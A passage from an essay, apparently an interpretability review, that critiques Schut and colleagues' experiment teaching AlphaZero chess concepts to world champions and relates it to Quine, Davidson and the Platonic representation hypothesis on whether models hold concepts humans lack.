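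The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept v only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining directions. Together, the filters kept about 17 in every 1,000 directions.

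AlphaZero's network processed both sets of games, so the human side of the comparison contains AlphaZero's representations of positions from grandmasters' games rather than the grandmasters' own concepts. An idea that every grandmaster knows could pass as new if it rarely comes up in their games. The filter may also favor AlphaZero's games, because the directions came from them.

Chess at least has a shared international literature to compare with. If a researcher applied the same filter to a music model and used only Western recordings to represent human music, a direction for rast, a mode Arab and Turkish musicians already know, might be mistaken for a new concept.

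### Teaching four champions

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each person. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

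| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(For the fourth grandmaster, the paper prints a gain of 6 percent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

One concept involves provoking a small weakness that becomes useful much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. By then the pawn had moved, which left Black's king more exposed. White could then sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the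 first four puzzles and two of the last four.

All four champions improved, but the evidence that they learned particular concepts is weak. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error must be too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and a net gain of 11 puzzles from 8 rises and 2 falls gives a standard error of at least 0.3. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a 5 percent chance that 8 or more of the 10 scores that changed would rise.

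The main text of Schut and colleagues' paper describes no control group. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a champion may simply have learned to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think players this strong are less prone to it because they already look for unusual ideas, and they present the study as a proof of concept. A controlled version could use the same number of champions, with each studying solutions for two concepts and then solving new puzzles for those two and two others. If scores rose equally for all four concepts, the champions would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

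No one seems to have repeated the teaching experiment outside chess. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended the search for concepts to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The features Poupart describes resemble familiar ideas, such as the safety of pieces and threats by a rook, and the study didn't involve teaching anyone. The experiment would show less in law or morality than in chess, where a move is good if it helps to win. Students taught a model's moral concept could only learn to agree with the model, which wouldn't show that the concept was worth having.

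### Quine: could anything settle what the word means?

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who studies an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "attached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an attached part of one. The linguist can't settle the matter by pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one, because "is the same as" also has to be translated, and someone who prefers rabbit parts can translate it as "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything that speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

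"Lack" has a milder version of this problem. Gemma's shorter answers fit "brief", "incomplete" and "without extras" equally well. More tests would help. For example, a request for "a long lack answer" contradicts itself if "lack" means "brief", but makes sense if it means "incomplete". The philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine in a similar way in 1975, arguing that if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, speakers should agree that a brown rabbit with one white foot counts as "white gavagai". Testing a word in combination with others can rule out translations that still fit when the word is tested by itself, which is a good reason to train new words that work inside ordinary sentences.

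Quine thought that some choices would remain open after every possible test, and looking inside the model doesn't obviously change this. A direction that is active for every rabbit is also active for every attached rabbit part. In a related case, the two SAE dictionaries that split a circle of notes at different points describe the same activations equally well.

If Quine is right, there may be no single correct interpretation of a direction that we say means "brevity". His argument doesn't undermine claims about what the direction does, such as that adding it shortens answers or that the model treats two inputs alike. It also gives no special reason to think of models as alien, because Quine believed it also applies to two people who speak the same language.

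### Davidson: could a concept be beyond translation?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim draw human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, with a region for concepts that only machines have. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a conceptual scheme that lies wholly outside our own. To treat noises as a language, we need reason to think that the speaker is saying things about the world, many of them true. We find that out by translating what the speaker says. So no evidence could show both that the noises are a language and that we can't translate any of it.

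Davidson also doubted that we can clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs when translation partly fails. We can notice that someone disagrees with us only if we agree about a great deal else, and then we can often describe the disagreement either way. In the case of AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, AlphaZero may have a concept that champions lack, or it may share their concept of an exposed king and judge more accurately how much that exposure is worth in this position. Schut and colleagues lean toward the second description when they say the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They also relate the bishop concept to labels that players already use, such as control of space.

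Davidson's argument is compatible with concepts that have no short name, concepts that take effort to learn, and the claim that AlphaZero applies known ideas in unfamiliar ways. It counts against the claim that researchers have found, or could find, a model whose conceptual scheme nobody could even partly understand.

Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that this makes reality depend too much on what we can grasp. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They couldn't understand general relativity, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. We might be in their position with a future model. We can't test this with the AlphaZero study, because its first filter removed every direction that a student failed to learn.

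Davidson was also writing about speakers with beliefs, and much of how a network responds to its inputs doesn't involve beliefs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make no difference to people but drastically alter a model's output. A model could respond reliably to a pattern that nobody can describe. That pattern would be the model's own concept in the thin sense of a distinction that organizes its behavior. Davidson's argument doesn't rule out concepts of this kind.

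### Do models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one learns from text and another from images, because the data all come from the same world. If all good models end up representing the world in the same way, concepts that belong to only one model or one tradition should become rare.

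One measure that Huh and colleagues used compares each item's neighbors in two models. It finds the ten items most similar to it in each model and calculates the share that appear in both lists. If a photograph and its caption have two neighbors in common, the score is 0.2. With 1,000 items, chance would give about 0.01. Scores between language and image models rose with the models' ability but reached only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

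*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) provides some support. It reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game. The rules of chess and the aim of winning may account for this, however. Anyone who wants to win at chess has to care about the king's safety, but music and morality have no such common aim.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that larger models won't automatically come to share our concepts, and that superhuman models will probably widen the gap between their concepts and ours. They may be right, but a model can also outplay people by calculating further with concepts people already have. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one possible source of superhuman play.

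Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, offer more direct evidence against convergence from a chess transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes could decode human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in the model's early layers, but with 50 to 65 percent accuracy in deeper layers. The researchers describe the deeper representations as alien, though the concepts might still be there in a form that the probes couldn't read. They also report that the model's rating drops from 2750 to nearer amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. Some of what looks alien may therefore be patterns tied to familiar positions, which would be a limitation of the model rather than a deeper understanding of the game.

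Agreement between models also wouldn't show that they had converged on an accurate representation of the world, because two music models that both learned mostly from Western recordings could agree by sharing a bias. A better test would train one model only on Western recordings and another only on Turkish ones, then give both the same new clips from each tradition and compare which clips each model represents as most similar. If the models agreed about instruments but not about modes, the convergence hypothesis would hold for timbre but not for makam.
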